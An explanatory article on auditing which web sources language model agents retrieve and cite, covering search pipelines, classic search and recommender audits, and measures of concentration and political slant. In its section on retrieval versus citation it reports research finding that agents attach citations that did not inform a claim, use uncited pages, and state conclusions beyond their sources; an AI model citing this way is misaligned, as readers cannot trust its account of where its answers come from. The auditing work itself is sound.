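# Auditing which sources language model agents choose to search and cite

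## How an agent searches the web and chooses its sources

A language model agent is a language model that can call outside tools and decides when and how to use them. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek act as agents when they answer from the web. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the model composes an answer with links to some of them. Many sites may cover a subject, but a reader usually sees fewer than ten of them in the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the selection systematically favors certain people or outlets. An outlet is the publisher behind a page, and studies usually identify it by its web domain.

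In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents across its markets used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% called them their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Of respondents in the 27 markets where the Institute asked about clicking through, 9% used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often went on to the original story. By their own account, more than half of these chatbot users do not regularly click through.

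### From question to answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives a worked example in which a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on certain immune cells.

The model first decides whether to search or answer from what it learned in training. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events, current prices or facts that may have changed, and answers directly on established science, mathematics or coding concepts. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see) can make the model search more or less readily. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models and found that the instructions affected how often a model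 searched, but less than the model itself did. ChatGPT users can also force a search from the menu.

In the CCR8 case, the word "latest" makes a search very likely. Without a search, a trade journal with this week's trial results could not appear in the answer, but an outlet well represented in the model's training data still could. Amani and colleagues found that up to about 5% of the addresses these assistants cited came from outside the search results, and Wikipedia dominated that group for ChatGPT.

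Next the model turns the question into search queries. ChatGPT might start with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", which contains a technical term and a year that the researcher never typed. The year favours recently dated pages, and the technical term favours outlets that use it. Queries can also include details about the user. In OpenAI's example, someone who has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for restaurants nearby, and the query may become one for vegan restaurants in that city. The language of the query matters even more for some publishers. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in searches recorded between March and July 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about two thirds of their runs on Chinese questions. Searching only in English puts a Chinese newspaper at a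 disadvantage before any results are ranked.

The queries then go to the search tool, the search engine or index that chooses which results the model receives. Another company may run it. OpenAI names Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as a recipient of ChatGPT's queries in *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. When Claude first gained web search, the programmer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, found Brave Search on Anthropic's list of subprocessors, and Claude's ten results for a query about pelicans matched Brave's exactly. That evidence dates from March 2025, and the arrangement may have changed since. An outlet's place in the results therefore depends on a ranking that the model's developer may not control. These rankings also differ. Amani and colleagues found Reddit and YouTube prominent in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but absent from Claude's.

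Developers and publishers can also narrow the list at this point. Developers who build products on these models can restrict a search to chosen domains or exclude domains from it; OpenAI allows up to 100 of either, according to its guide to the web search tool. Publishers can use a site's robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages for an index, which pages they may visit. According to OpenAI's overview of its crawlers, a site that turns away OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a navigational link. If OpenAI learns the address of a blocked page from another search provider, it may still show the link and title in its Atlas browser, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*. A separate crawler, GPTBot, gathers training data, so a publisher can block it and still appear in search.

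Systems differ in how much of each page the model reads. Some search tools return a snippet of a few hundred characters, while others return long extracts. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports an experiment in which a GPT-5.4 agent used Exa, another company's search tool, which supplied five results per search with up to 10,000 characters of text from each. Agents that use OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page or look for a phrase within it, and the developer's log lists these as separate actions. Anthropic's recent Claude models can write and run a small program that filters the results, so that only the parts it keeps reach the context window, the text that the model can take into account. An outlet benefits at this stage if the needed fact is in the snippet rather than far down a page that the agent never opens.

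After looking at the first results, the agent may search again. ChatGPT, for example, might send the query "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names an experimental drug aimed at CCR8 that the researcher did not mention. The first results can therefore influence what the agent looks for next, which favors sources that have covered it. Later queries can also name a specific outlet. In the runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking that Jiang and colleagues recorded, more than half of the queries after the first round contained the operator "site:", which confines a search to one website or domain. The model chose these sites before seeing what they had on the point. Developers who deploy the agent can cap the number of searches; Anthropic estimates that a single fact takes one to three and a comparison ten or more.

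Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations, leaving out much of what the search tool returned. The *CITECHOICE* (2026) agent retrieved a median of 12 different documents per question and cited six. The product's designers also decide how prominently the links appear and whether users must click a button to see a further list of sources.

### Retrieved, read, used and cited

A page is *retrieved* if the search tool returns it to the agent, *read* if any of its text reaches the model, *used* if that text changes what the answer says, and *cited* if the answer names or links to it. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) similarly treats exposure, citation and influence on the answer as separate outcomes to measure.

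Even official documentation can blur the difference between retrieving a page and reading it. OpenAI's developer guide describes a "sources" field, usually longer than the list of citations, first as all the URLs the search retrieved and then as those the model "consulted". But a model may not have consulted every page it retrieved. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that, in a test of research reports, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the full page for only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 for only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, so it had read some of the text of the pages it didn't open. It is harder to tell how much Claude had read, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in an encrypted form that the model can use but outside researchers cannot inspect.

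A model can use a source without citing it, or cite a source it didn't use. For example, it can write a sentence from memory and then look for a page to cite for it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this and judged roughly one in seven citations unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They used models small enough to run on free computing time, so the rate in commercial assistants may differ. Their standard of faithfulness resembles the one in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement, so even a correct and relevant link can be unfaithful.

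A page can also contribute to an answer without being cited. Amani and colleagues split answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok into single claims and checked each claim against the pages the search retrieved. Depending on the system and setting, 14% to 53% of the claims were supported by a retrieved page that the answer didn't cite, but by none of the pages it did cite. This suggests that the systems used pages without citing them but doesn't establish it, because the model may have learned the same facts in training.

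Retrieving, reading, using and citing a source also differ in how easily an outsider can observe them. Anyone can record the citations. Retrieved pages appear in some developer interfaces, in the personal data that users can request from the companies, and in the data that ChatGPT's servers stream to the browser. Logs give a partial record of which pages the agent reads, but no log records which ones it uses. To find out whether an agent used a page, a researcher has to change or remove the page and see whether the answer changes.

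### What an audit is

An audit in this field is a planned test of how a system behaves. The auditor chooses the inputs or collects them from real users, records the outputs, and compares them with some standard. The auditor is usually from outside the company, which has an obvious interest in the results of tests on its own product. Amani and colleagues list what the companies do not disclose, including the models' full internal reasoning, the ranking algorithms and the retrieval pipelines. If the sources in an answer look skewed, an outside auditor cannot tell from the answer alone whether the cause is the model, its system prompt, the search tool or the publishers' crawler rules.

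Outsiders also have to decide which version of a product to test. The developer interface is cheaper to query many thousands of times than the consumer app, and it returns more detail. But when Jiang and colleagues pooled everything that OpenAI's developer interface and Google Search returned for their 80 questions, the pool contained only about a quarter of the pages ChatGPT had cited. An audit through the developer interface therefore tests a related system, and its results may not apply to what the public sees.

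Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a typical external audit. Over 14 days in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day reporting from six regional BBC services. They scored the answers and recorded every URL the chatbots cited.

Whether an answer is correct and supported by its citations is a separate question from which sources the assistant chooses. A large literature deals with the first question. Singha Roy and colleagues, for example, found that in every system they tested, at least a fifth of the conclusions went materially beyond what the cited documents supported, a result that doesn't depend on who published the documents. But an assistant could quote its sources accurately and still rely on a single newspaper for every answer. In the Stanford audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 were almost equally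 accurate, at 95.6% and 95.0%, yet Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%. The researchers attribute such gaps at least partly to the BBC's efforts to keep AI crawlers out, which some companies may respect more than others.

The two questions can still apply to a single answer. One chatbot in the same audit was asked for India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot retrieved an English-language industry portal that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. Someone checking the answer against the portal would find nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the choice of page.

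### When a preference is sound

A strong preference for some sources may simply be good judgement. OpenAI's developer guide illustrates domain filters with a question about semaglutide, a diabetes drug. The example limits the search to five sites, including PubMed, the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, choices to which few doctors would object. An agent also has good reason to avoid many pages on the open web. An audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, cited in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated. An agent with no preferences among outlets could screen out such pages only by judging their content, and a publisher's record is useful evidence when the agent cannot check a claim itself.

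Amani and colleagues report that the assistants favoured more "authoritative" domains, but they measured authority with the Tranco list, which ranks sites by popularity. Reddit and YouTube rank very high on it, while a small specialist journal ranks low however careful its editors are. This makes it hard to tell whether the assistants prefer reliable sources or popular ones.

An auditor cannot say that a source's share of citations is too high without a baseline distribution of sources to compare it with, and the right baseline depends on the question. An agent that goes straight to the FDA for the approved dose of semaglutide does what a pharmacist would do. But when a user asks whether the FDA approved a drug too quickly, an agent that relies on the FDA alone leaves out the agency's critics.

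## Sock puppets and query logs in audits of search engines and recommenders

Researchers who audit AI agents took most of their methods from earlier studies of search engines and recommenders, the systems that suggest what to watch or read next. Some of those studies used *sock puppets*, artificial accounts or browser profiles that the auditor controls and that differ from one another in one chosen trait, such as location or viewing history. Auditors can use them to test what makes a system's output change, although the users are invented. Other studies used *query logs*, records of the searches people made, the results they received and what they did with them. These logs describe real people, but it is hard to tell from them whether the system or the person caused a particular behavior or result.

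### From housing audits to algorithm audits

The word "audit" in this sense comes from studies that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés of equal quality and varied the name, for example Emily or Lakisha. Because they assigned the names at random, a difference in the replies pointed to the name as the cause. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar tests for online platforms.

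Sandvig and colleagues opened with SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight on the list, and they adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights, even when these were longer and more expensive. Travel agents could see the better flights further down and complained. Other kinds of favouritism are harder to spot. Someone with a worrying symptom may be as happy with Google's own health pages as with WebMD or the Mayo Clinic, so they may never notice that Google's pages always come first. Sandvig and colleagues argued that only systematic testing would uncover patterns like this.

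They compared five designs. In a *code audit*, researchers read the algorithm. The team doubted this would reveal much, because a complex program's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed about what that part did. In a *noninvasive user audit*, people report what a platform showed them or share their searches and results. This captures real use, but the people differ in many ways at once, so if poorer users get worse results, the auditor cannot say why. In a *scraping audit*, a script sends many requests and saves the responses. This shows what the platform returns to those requests, but not how it would treat a different user.

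A *sock puppet audit* most resembles the résumé studies, because programs pose as users who differ in a trait the researcher chose. A *crowdsourced audit* replaces the programs with people the researcher pays or recruits to run assigned searches. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, mainly because automating fake accounts risked violating American computer-misuse law and the platforms' terms of service. They expected sock puppets to be unworkable in many important cases. Researchers used them anyway, and by 2023 one team had run 100,000 on YouTube.

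### Separating personalization from noise

Two people who search Google for the same words may get different results because Google personalizes them. Results can also differ for reasons unrelated to who is searching. Search engines constantly update their indexes, their data centres can hold slightly different versions, and the companies run experiments on some visitors. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, worked out how to separate this noise from personalization. They first published the method in 2013, and their measurements date from late 2012 and early 2013.

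A previous search could add noise to the results of the next one. When the team searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. To measure how long this effect lasted, they searched for "test" and then "touring" in one browser, and for only "touring" in another. When the two searches in the first browser were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared only seven of ten results for "touring" on average. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the team waited 11 minutes between searches in all later tests.

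They also sent each query from all accounts at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses to the same server address. They added a control account identical to one of the others. In the gender test, for example, one account was male, one female and one "other", and the control was a second female account. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise, so the team counted only larger differences as personalization.

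To find out how much personalization real people received, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through the team's server. At the same time, two scripts ran every search from newly created accounts. The measure was a subtraction:

personalization = (how often the person's results differed from a new account's) − (how often the two new accounts' results differed from each other)

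Averaged over positions on the page, this came to 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. Results at the top of the page varied less than those at the bottom.

The team then used sock puppets to look for the traits responsible, running 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, out of a list that also included age, gender, browser, past searches and past clicks. In one of these tests, the team assigned each of ten accounts on each engine a well-known news site, such as Fox News. Each account ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on its assigned site whenever it appeared in the top ten. After a month, neither Google nor Bing ranked the sites noticeably higher for the accounts that clicked on them.

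A month of artificial clicks is short compared with years of real use, so the test could have missed an effect that takes longer to appear. Sock puppets also reveal only the effects of traits the auditor thinks to vary. The Mechanical Turk participants all reached Google through the same internet address, yet Google showed them shops near different places, so it must have learned their locations in some other way.

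### Virtual agents after the 2020 election

By 2020, researchers could rent computers around the world and run hundreds of sock puppets at once. These sock puppets, often called "virtual agents", are simple scripts that type preset queries into a browser and save the results. Unlike language model agents, they make no choices of their own.

On 13 March 2021, de León, Makhortykh and colleagues ran 360 virtual agents on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), with 40 agents per engine in each of Ohio, California and London. They gave the agents 11 queries about the false claim that fraud had cost Donald Trump the 2020 US presidential election. The scripts cleared the browser's data between searches so that no search could affect the next.

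The choice of engine affected the results far more than the location did. Google's news results in California and Ohio shared 90% of their domains, and its London results shared more than 60% with those in either state. But within any one location, Google and Bing shared only 10% to 13% of their domains. The content also differed by engine. Among articles that at least mentioned the fraud claim, 48% of Google's debunked it in detail, compared with 32% of DuckDuckGo's and 25% of Bing's. Articles that supported the claim made up 12% of DuckDuckGo's, 6% of Bing's and 3% of Google's.

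de León and colleagues had expected phrases popular with believers in the claim to bring up more articles that supported it. Instead, "stopthesteal" brought up none. On DuckDuckGo and Bing, the plain query "voter fraud 2020" produced the most supportive articles, while on Google the same words led almost entirely to articles that rejected the claim.

The agents sent the same queries at the same time from the same locations, so most of the difference between engines must come from the engines themselves. The audit cannot show whether the cause is each engine's index or its ranking. The comparison between locations is a little less secure because the agents ran on machines rented from Amazon. In 2012, Hannák and colleagues found that Google treated 9 of 22 Amazon machines in Virginia as if they were in Britain, and so stopped using Amazon's machines. A similar error in 2021 could have distorted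 the differences between locations, but it could hardly explain so large a gap between engines.

A single day's results can also be unrepresentative, especially for news. In *Novelty in news search*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and colleagues (2022) repeated each of nine queries every 21 minutes during the vote count, on five engines, from Oregon and Frankfurt. They began with 240 agents, four for each combination of engine, region, browser and type of query, to average out random reshuffling of the results. Because the count took days, they cut the number to one agent per combination and kept only the election queries to stay within budget. They found that new stories appeared at different rates for the two candidates, most strikingly for "donald trump" on Bing in Oregon.

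*Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025) audited Google and Bing before the 2024 election and found that both tended to prioritize left-leaning media, to a degree that depended on which party the query concerned. That finding alone does not establish that the engines favour the left, because more of the outlets covering the subject may have been left-leaning, or other sites may have linked to left-leaning outlets more often.

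### YouTube and the missing comparison

Recommenders are harder to audit than search engines because they respond to what a person has already watched, and their recommendations affect what the person watches next. Early audits of YouTube used sock puppets with no viewing history, which could not show what the site recommended to a committed partisan. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) therefore trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each one watch 30 seconds of 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. They then recorded the homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

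The top video on the homepage was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right sock puppets and very left 58% of the time for very-left ones. Following the recommendations made little difference to how extreme the videos were. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average score of the very-right videos that the sock puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic supplied at most 2.5% of recommendations, but about a third of the sock puppets encountered at least one.

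An earlier version of the same audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), drew a more alarming conclusion. It reported that the site led users to "increasingly radical content", based on a rise from 0.78 to 0.83. The published version reported slightly smaller increases and described them as statistically significant but substantively small. With millions of recommended videos, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so auditors also have to decide how large a difference matters.

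Even a large difference would not have shown that the recommender caused it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks would attribute the visit to the hat's page to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. To measure the recommender's effect, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have done without it.

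Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply that comparison. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three stopped copying the person and chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule: the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The team defined the user's preference as

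preference = (partisanship of what the real person watched) − (partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched)

A positive difference means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was positive for all three rules, largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and small for people who watched mostly centrist videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations nearly vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

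These results are more consistent with the sock-puppet audit than they first appear. Haroon and colleagues' very-right sock puppets had watched only very-right videos, and YouTube then recommended a mixture that leaned right but was less one-sided than their viewing history. The recommendations look biased compared with a balanced selection, but moderate compared with what the sock puppets had already watched.

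Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not observe anyone using YouTube without recommendations. The site had recommended many of the videos that the real people watched, so some of what the team counts as preference may come from earlier recommendations. The experiments took place in early 2023, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so they cannot show whether earlier complaints about the site were justified.

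### What people were shown and what they chose

For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues at Northeastern University recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 to install a browser extension that collected Google results from their computers. A companion paper, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, describes how the extension ran preset political queries at the same moment in a normal window and an incognito one. Because the researchers chose the queries, this was closer to a crowdsourced audit than to a study of query logs.

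Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which personalization shields people from opposing views. They also found that results near the bottom of the page came from more left-leaning outlets than those at the top, so the average lean moved to the right when they gave more weight to the top positions.

Robertson, Green and colleagues next recorded people's own searches in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), which followed several hundred volunteers around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. They distinguished *exposure* (the links Google showed a person), *follows* (the links the person visited straight after seeing them there) and *overall engagement* (everything the person visited on the web, by whatever route). Earlier studies had often merged the three.

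The team scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a large Twitter panel) to +1 (shared only by Republicans in the panel). They compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| What the researchers recorded | Gap between strong partisans, 2018 | Gap between strong partisans, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
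| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed the two groups was about as large as the gap between the scores of *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The gap in what they visited overall was comparable to that between Fox News and Breitbart. Strong Republicans also generally visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats, but Google did not show them more of it.

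Exposure and engagement differed largely because of users' own choices. Google tended to return similar mainstream outlets to everyone, but strong Republicans more often picked right-leaning outlets from those results, and people on both sides also reached partisan sites without using Google. A researcher would have needed both the results pages and the browsing histories to see this, because the results pages alone would have missed most of the difference and the histories alone might have led the researcher to blame the search engine for it.

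The small gap in exposure also depended partly on what people searched for. In 2020, Google showed strong Republicans slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for the wording of queries. They conclude that users' choices, more than Google's algorithm, drive contact with partisan news. Their logs support that conclusion for differences between groups, but are weaker evidence about Google's influence on all users at once, because people can only follow the links Google shows them and no one in the study used a version of Google with a different ranking.

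### What changes with a language model agent

Many of these methods also work for agents. An auditor can send paired questions at the same moment, changing one trait, and include an identical pair to measure the noise. The auditor can start a new conversation with the memory feature off instead of waiting 11 minutes to keep one search from affecting the next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' comparison is also useful because a skewed set of citations is evidence against the agent only if some other way of choosing, such as taking the top search results, would have produced a less skewed set.

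The biggest change from auditing search engines is that the agent writes the queries, so they are part of the behaviour under test. De León and colleagues could compare search engines cleanly because each one received exactly the same words. Two agents given the same question may write different queries. If one turns a question about the 2020 election into "voter fraud 2020" and the other into "stopthesteal", they may receive very different articles before either has chosen a source.

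With an agent, the distinction between exposure and engagement also no longer separates the product's choices from the user's. The pages an agent retrieves resemble the results Google showed Robertson's volunteers, and its citations resemble the links they followed. The volunteers chose which links to follow, so the researchers could attribute a partisan pattern in those links to them. When an agent picks from the results, the product makes that choice, and the user influences it only through the question and any other information the agent has about the user.

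Agents also don't produce a fixed results page. Hannák and colleagues could compare ten positions on one page with the same ten on another. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of results two lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. It equals 1 for identical sets. An agent may search once or five times, and one answer may cite three pages while another cites nine. Even if the nine include all three, the index is only 3/9, or 0.33, so a low score may mean only that one answer cited more pages.

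Identical runs can differ much more with language model agents than with search engines or recommenders. In one of Hannák and colleagues' tests, two identical browsers received almost the same set of Google results, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998. On YouTube, bots with identical histories still received different recommendations, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated most of their experiments. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, which adds more randomness. A small change in the first query can alter the results, which can alter the next query and eventually the citations.

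A single duplicate account is not enough to measure how much an agent's citations vary by chance. Suppose an agent cites a certain newspaper in half of all identical runs. Any two runs will then differ in whether they cite it half the time. If an auditor runs each of two versions of a question 100 times, the citation rates have to differ by about 14 percentage points to fall outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. For a five-point gap to pass the same test, the auditor needs about 770 runs of each version.

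## Measuring concentration, diversity and political slant

After enough runs, an auditor has a list of outlets with a count for each. To interpret the counts, the auditor has to decide what to measure and what to compare the result with. In the invented example below, a search tool returned 100 pages from five outlets to an agent, which cited 20 of those pages. Each outlet has a leaning score, which here places it on a political scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

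| Outlet | Times retrieved | Times cited | Leaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | −0.3 |
| B | 20 | 4 | −0.1 |
| C | 20 | 2 | +0.1 |
| D | 10 | 2 | +0.2 |
| E | 10 | 0 | +0.6 |

### Concentration

Concentration is how far citations gather on a few outlets. Most measures of it start from shares. If outlet i has xᵢ of X citations, its share is pᵢ = xᵢ / X, so outlet A has 40% of the retrieved pages and 60% of the citations. The *sum of squared shares* is

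S = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, is the sum of the outlets' squared shares. Squaring gives large outlets more weight. The index is 1 when one outlet has everything and 1/n when n outlets have equal shares. In the example, it is 0.26 for the retrieved pages and 0.42 for the citations, so the citations are more concentrated.

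The inverse, 1/S, is easier to interpret. This *effective number of outlets* is the number of equally cited outlets that would give the same concentration. It falls from 3.85 among the retrieved pages to 2.38 among the citations, although the citations still include four outlets.

*Entropy* gives small outlets more weight:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

An outlet with no citations adds nothing to the entropy. In the example, entropy falls from 2.12 to 1.57 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives another effective number of outlets, which falls from 4.35 to 2.97. Squared shares suit an auditor worried about one dominant outlet, while entropy suits one worried about small outlets disappearing.

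The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality, compares every outlet with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets and x̄ is their average count. The result is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when one outlet out of many has the entire count. It is 0.28 for the retrieved pages. For the 20 citations, it is 0.52 if the auditor includes outlet E with zero citations and 0.40 if the auditor drops E.

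Auditors often have to exclude uncited outlets from the Gini coefficient because nobody can list every site an agent might have cited. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calculated it over cited outlets only. Perplexity's models had a higher coefficient than Google's, even though their 20 most-cited outlets had a smaller share of citations, because Perplexity's models also cited many outlets only once or twice. When uncited outlets are excluded, an agent that always cites the same outlet gets a coefficient of 0, the value for perfect equality. The effective number of outlets avoids both problems, since uncited outlets don't change it and an agent that cites only one outlet gets a value of 1.

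Small samples exaggerate concentration on all these measures. If an agent picked 20 of the 100 retrieved pages at random, the effective number would average about 3.5, compared with 3.85 for all 100. Auditors should therefore compare systems on equal numbers of citations.

### Overlap between two lists

Two systems can be equally concentrated and cite entirely different outlets. For two sets of outlets, the formula for the Jaccard index, which Hannák and colleagues used on Google results, is

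J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example, all four cited outlets are among the five retrieved, so the index is 4/5, or 0.8. It doesn't depend on how often each outlet appears, so it would still be 0.8 if outlet A had received 17 of the 20 citations and the other three outlets one each.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed *rank-biased overlap* for ranked lists that share only some of their items. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain, it starts from the agreement at each depth d, written A_d, which is the fraction of the top d places that the two lists have in common. The overlap is a weighted sum of these agreements:

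RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The auditor chooses p, the *persistence*, between 0 and 1. A low value puts nearly all the weight on the top of the list. If two lists are identical except that the first two outlets are swapped, their agreement is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at every later depth, so their overlap is exactly p. An auditor who chose 0.9 would report that the lists are very similar, while one who chose 0.5 would report that they are only half alike, so a published overlap score means little unless p is reported with it.

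Ties, which are common in citation counts, cause another problem. If a script breaks ties alphabetically, it puts tied outlets in the same order in both lists and makes the lists look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano give three versions of the formula that handle ties. One treats tied items as sharing a rank, which seems right for two outlets with two citations each. The others treat a tie as missing information about which item comes first.

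### Leaning scores and where they come from

To measure political slant, auditors usually average the outlets' leaning scores sᵢ, weighted by their shares:

L = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

This gives −0.04 for the retrieved pages in the example and −0.17 for the citations. For search results, Robertson and colleagues gave more weight to links near the top of the page, where people click more. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) shows that changing this weighting can reverse the apparent slant of the same list of results. This happened for the queries "obamacare continue" and "medicare reform" when the researchers changed how quickly they assumed readers' attention fades down the page.

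An average slant score also doesn't show how widely the cited outlets differ. On the scale that Robertson and colleagues used, MSNBC is at −0.624 and Fox News at 0.608. An answer that cites each once averages almost exactly zero, and so does an answer that cites two outlets from the middle of the scale. Reporting the shares of left, centre and right outlets as well would distinguish the two cases.

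The scores themselves come from either audiences or raters. Audience-based scores, such as those that Robertson and colleagues used, depend on who shares an outlet's links. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and counted which domains their owners shared between 2011 and 2022. If r is the fraction of Republicans in the panel who shared a domain, and d is the fraction of Democrats, then

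score = (r − d) / (r + d)

CNN's score is −0.132, which means a Republican was about three quarters as likely as a Democrat to have shared a link to it.

Many audits use Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose expert raters place outlets in seven categories from far left to far right and separately rate their factual reliability.

The two kinds of score only partly agree. Yang and colleagues' scores had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with three earlier audience-based sets, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the outlets. The correlation was 0.77 with MBFC and 0.74 with AllSides, another rating service.

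Audience scores can mislead because they measure an outlet's audience rather than what it publishes. News 9, a television station in Oklahoma City, has a score of 0.297, which may reflect the politics of Oklahoma more than the station's reporting. The scores are even more misleading for foreign outlets. Yang used the *DomainDemo* scores and counted anything below −0.33 as left-leaning. That group included the French newspaper *Le Monde*, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC because American Democrats shared them more than Republicans did. Sharing by Americans is poor evidence of where these outlets stand in their own countries.

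A score of zero means that equal fractions of the two parties' voters shared an outlet, not that the outlet is neutral. Robertson and colleagues note that mainstream national outlets tend to score slightly left of zero on their scale, so a slightly negative average is not evidence of a left-leaning bias.

Expert ratings avoid these problems but cover far fewer outlets. Yang and colleagues scored more than 129,000 domains and found MBFC ratings for only 2,986 of them. To average the ratings, an auditor must also turn the labels into numbers. These are usually equally spaced, although nobody has shown that centre and centre-right are as far apart as right and far right.

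Raters can also disagree about the same links. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni et al., 2025) scored the reliability of news links from three AI models and Google News using both MBFC and a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sources were slightly less reliable than those of Google News by MBFC's ratings, but more reliable by Wikipedia's. This may be partly because the two lists cover different shares of the links. Judging by the sample sizes in the paper's tests, MBFC rated about 4,700 of the 5,446 links, while Wikipedia's list rated only about 3,000.

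Both kinds of score give an outlet one number for everything it publishes. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) tested a similar shortcut, which scores each tweet by its author's politics. They asked paid workers to judge 881 tweets without seeing who wrote them. When a tweet was strongly partisan, the author's leaning matched it about three quarters of the time or more. When it was mildly partisan or neutral, the author's leaning was almost no guide to the content. Outlet scores probably fail in the same way on routine news, which is much of what an agent cites.

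No single score solves all these problems, but an auditor can check whether a result depends on which score is used. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) repeated its analysis with several rival indices, and its main finding held. The partisanship of a user's location affected search results more than that of the user's search and browsing history.

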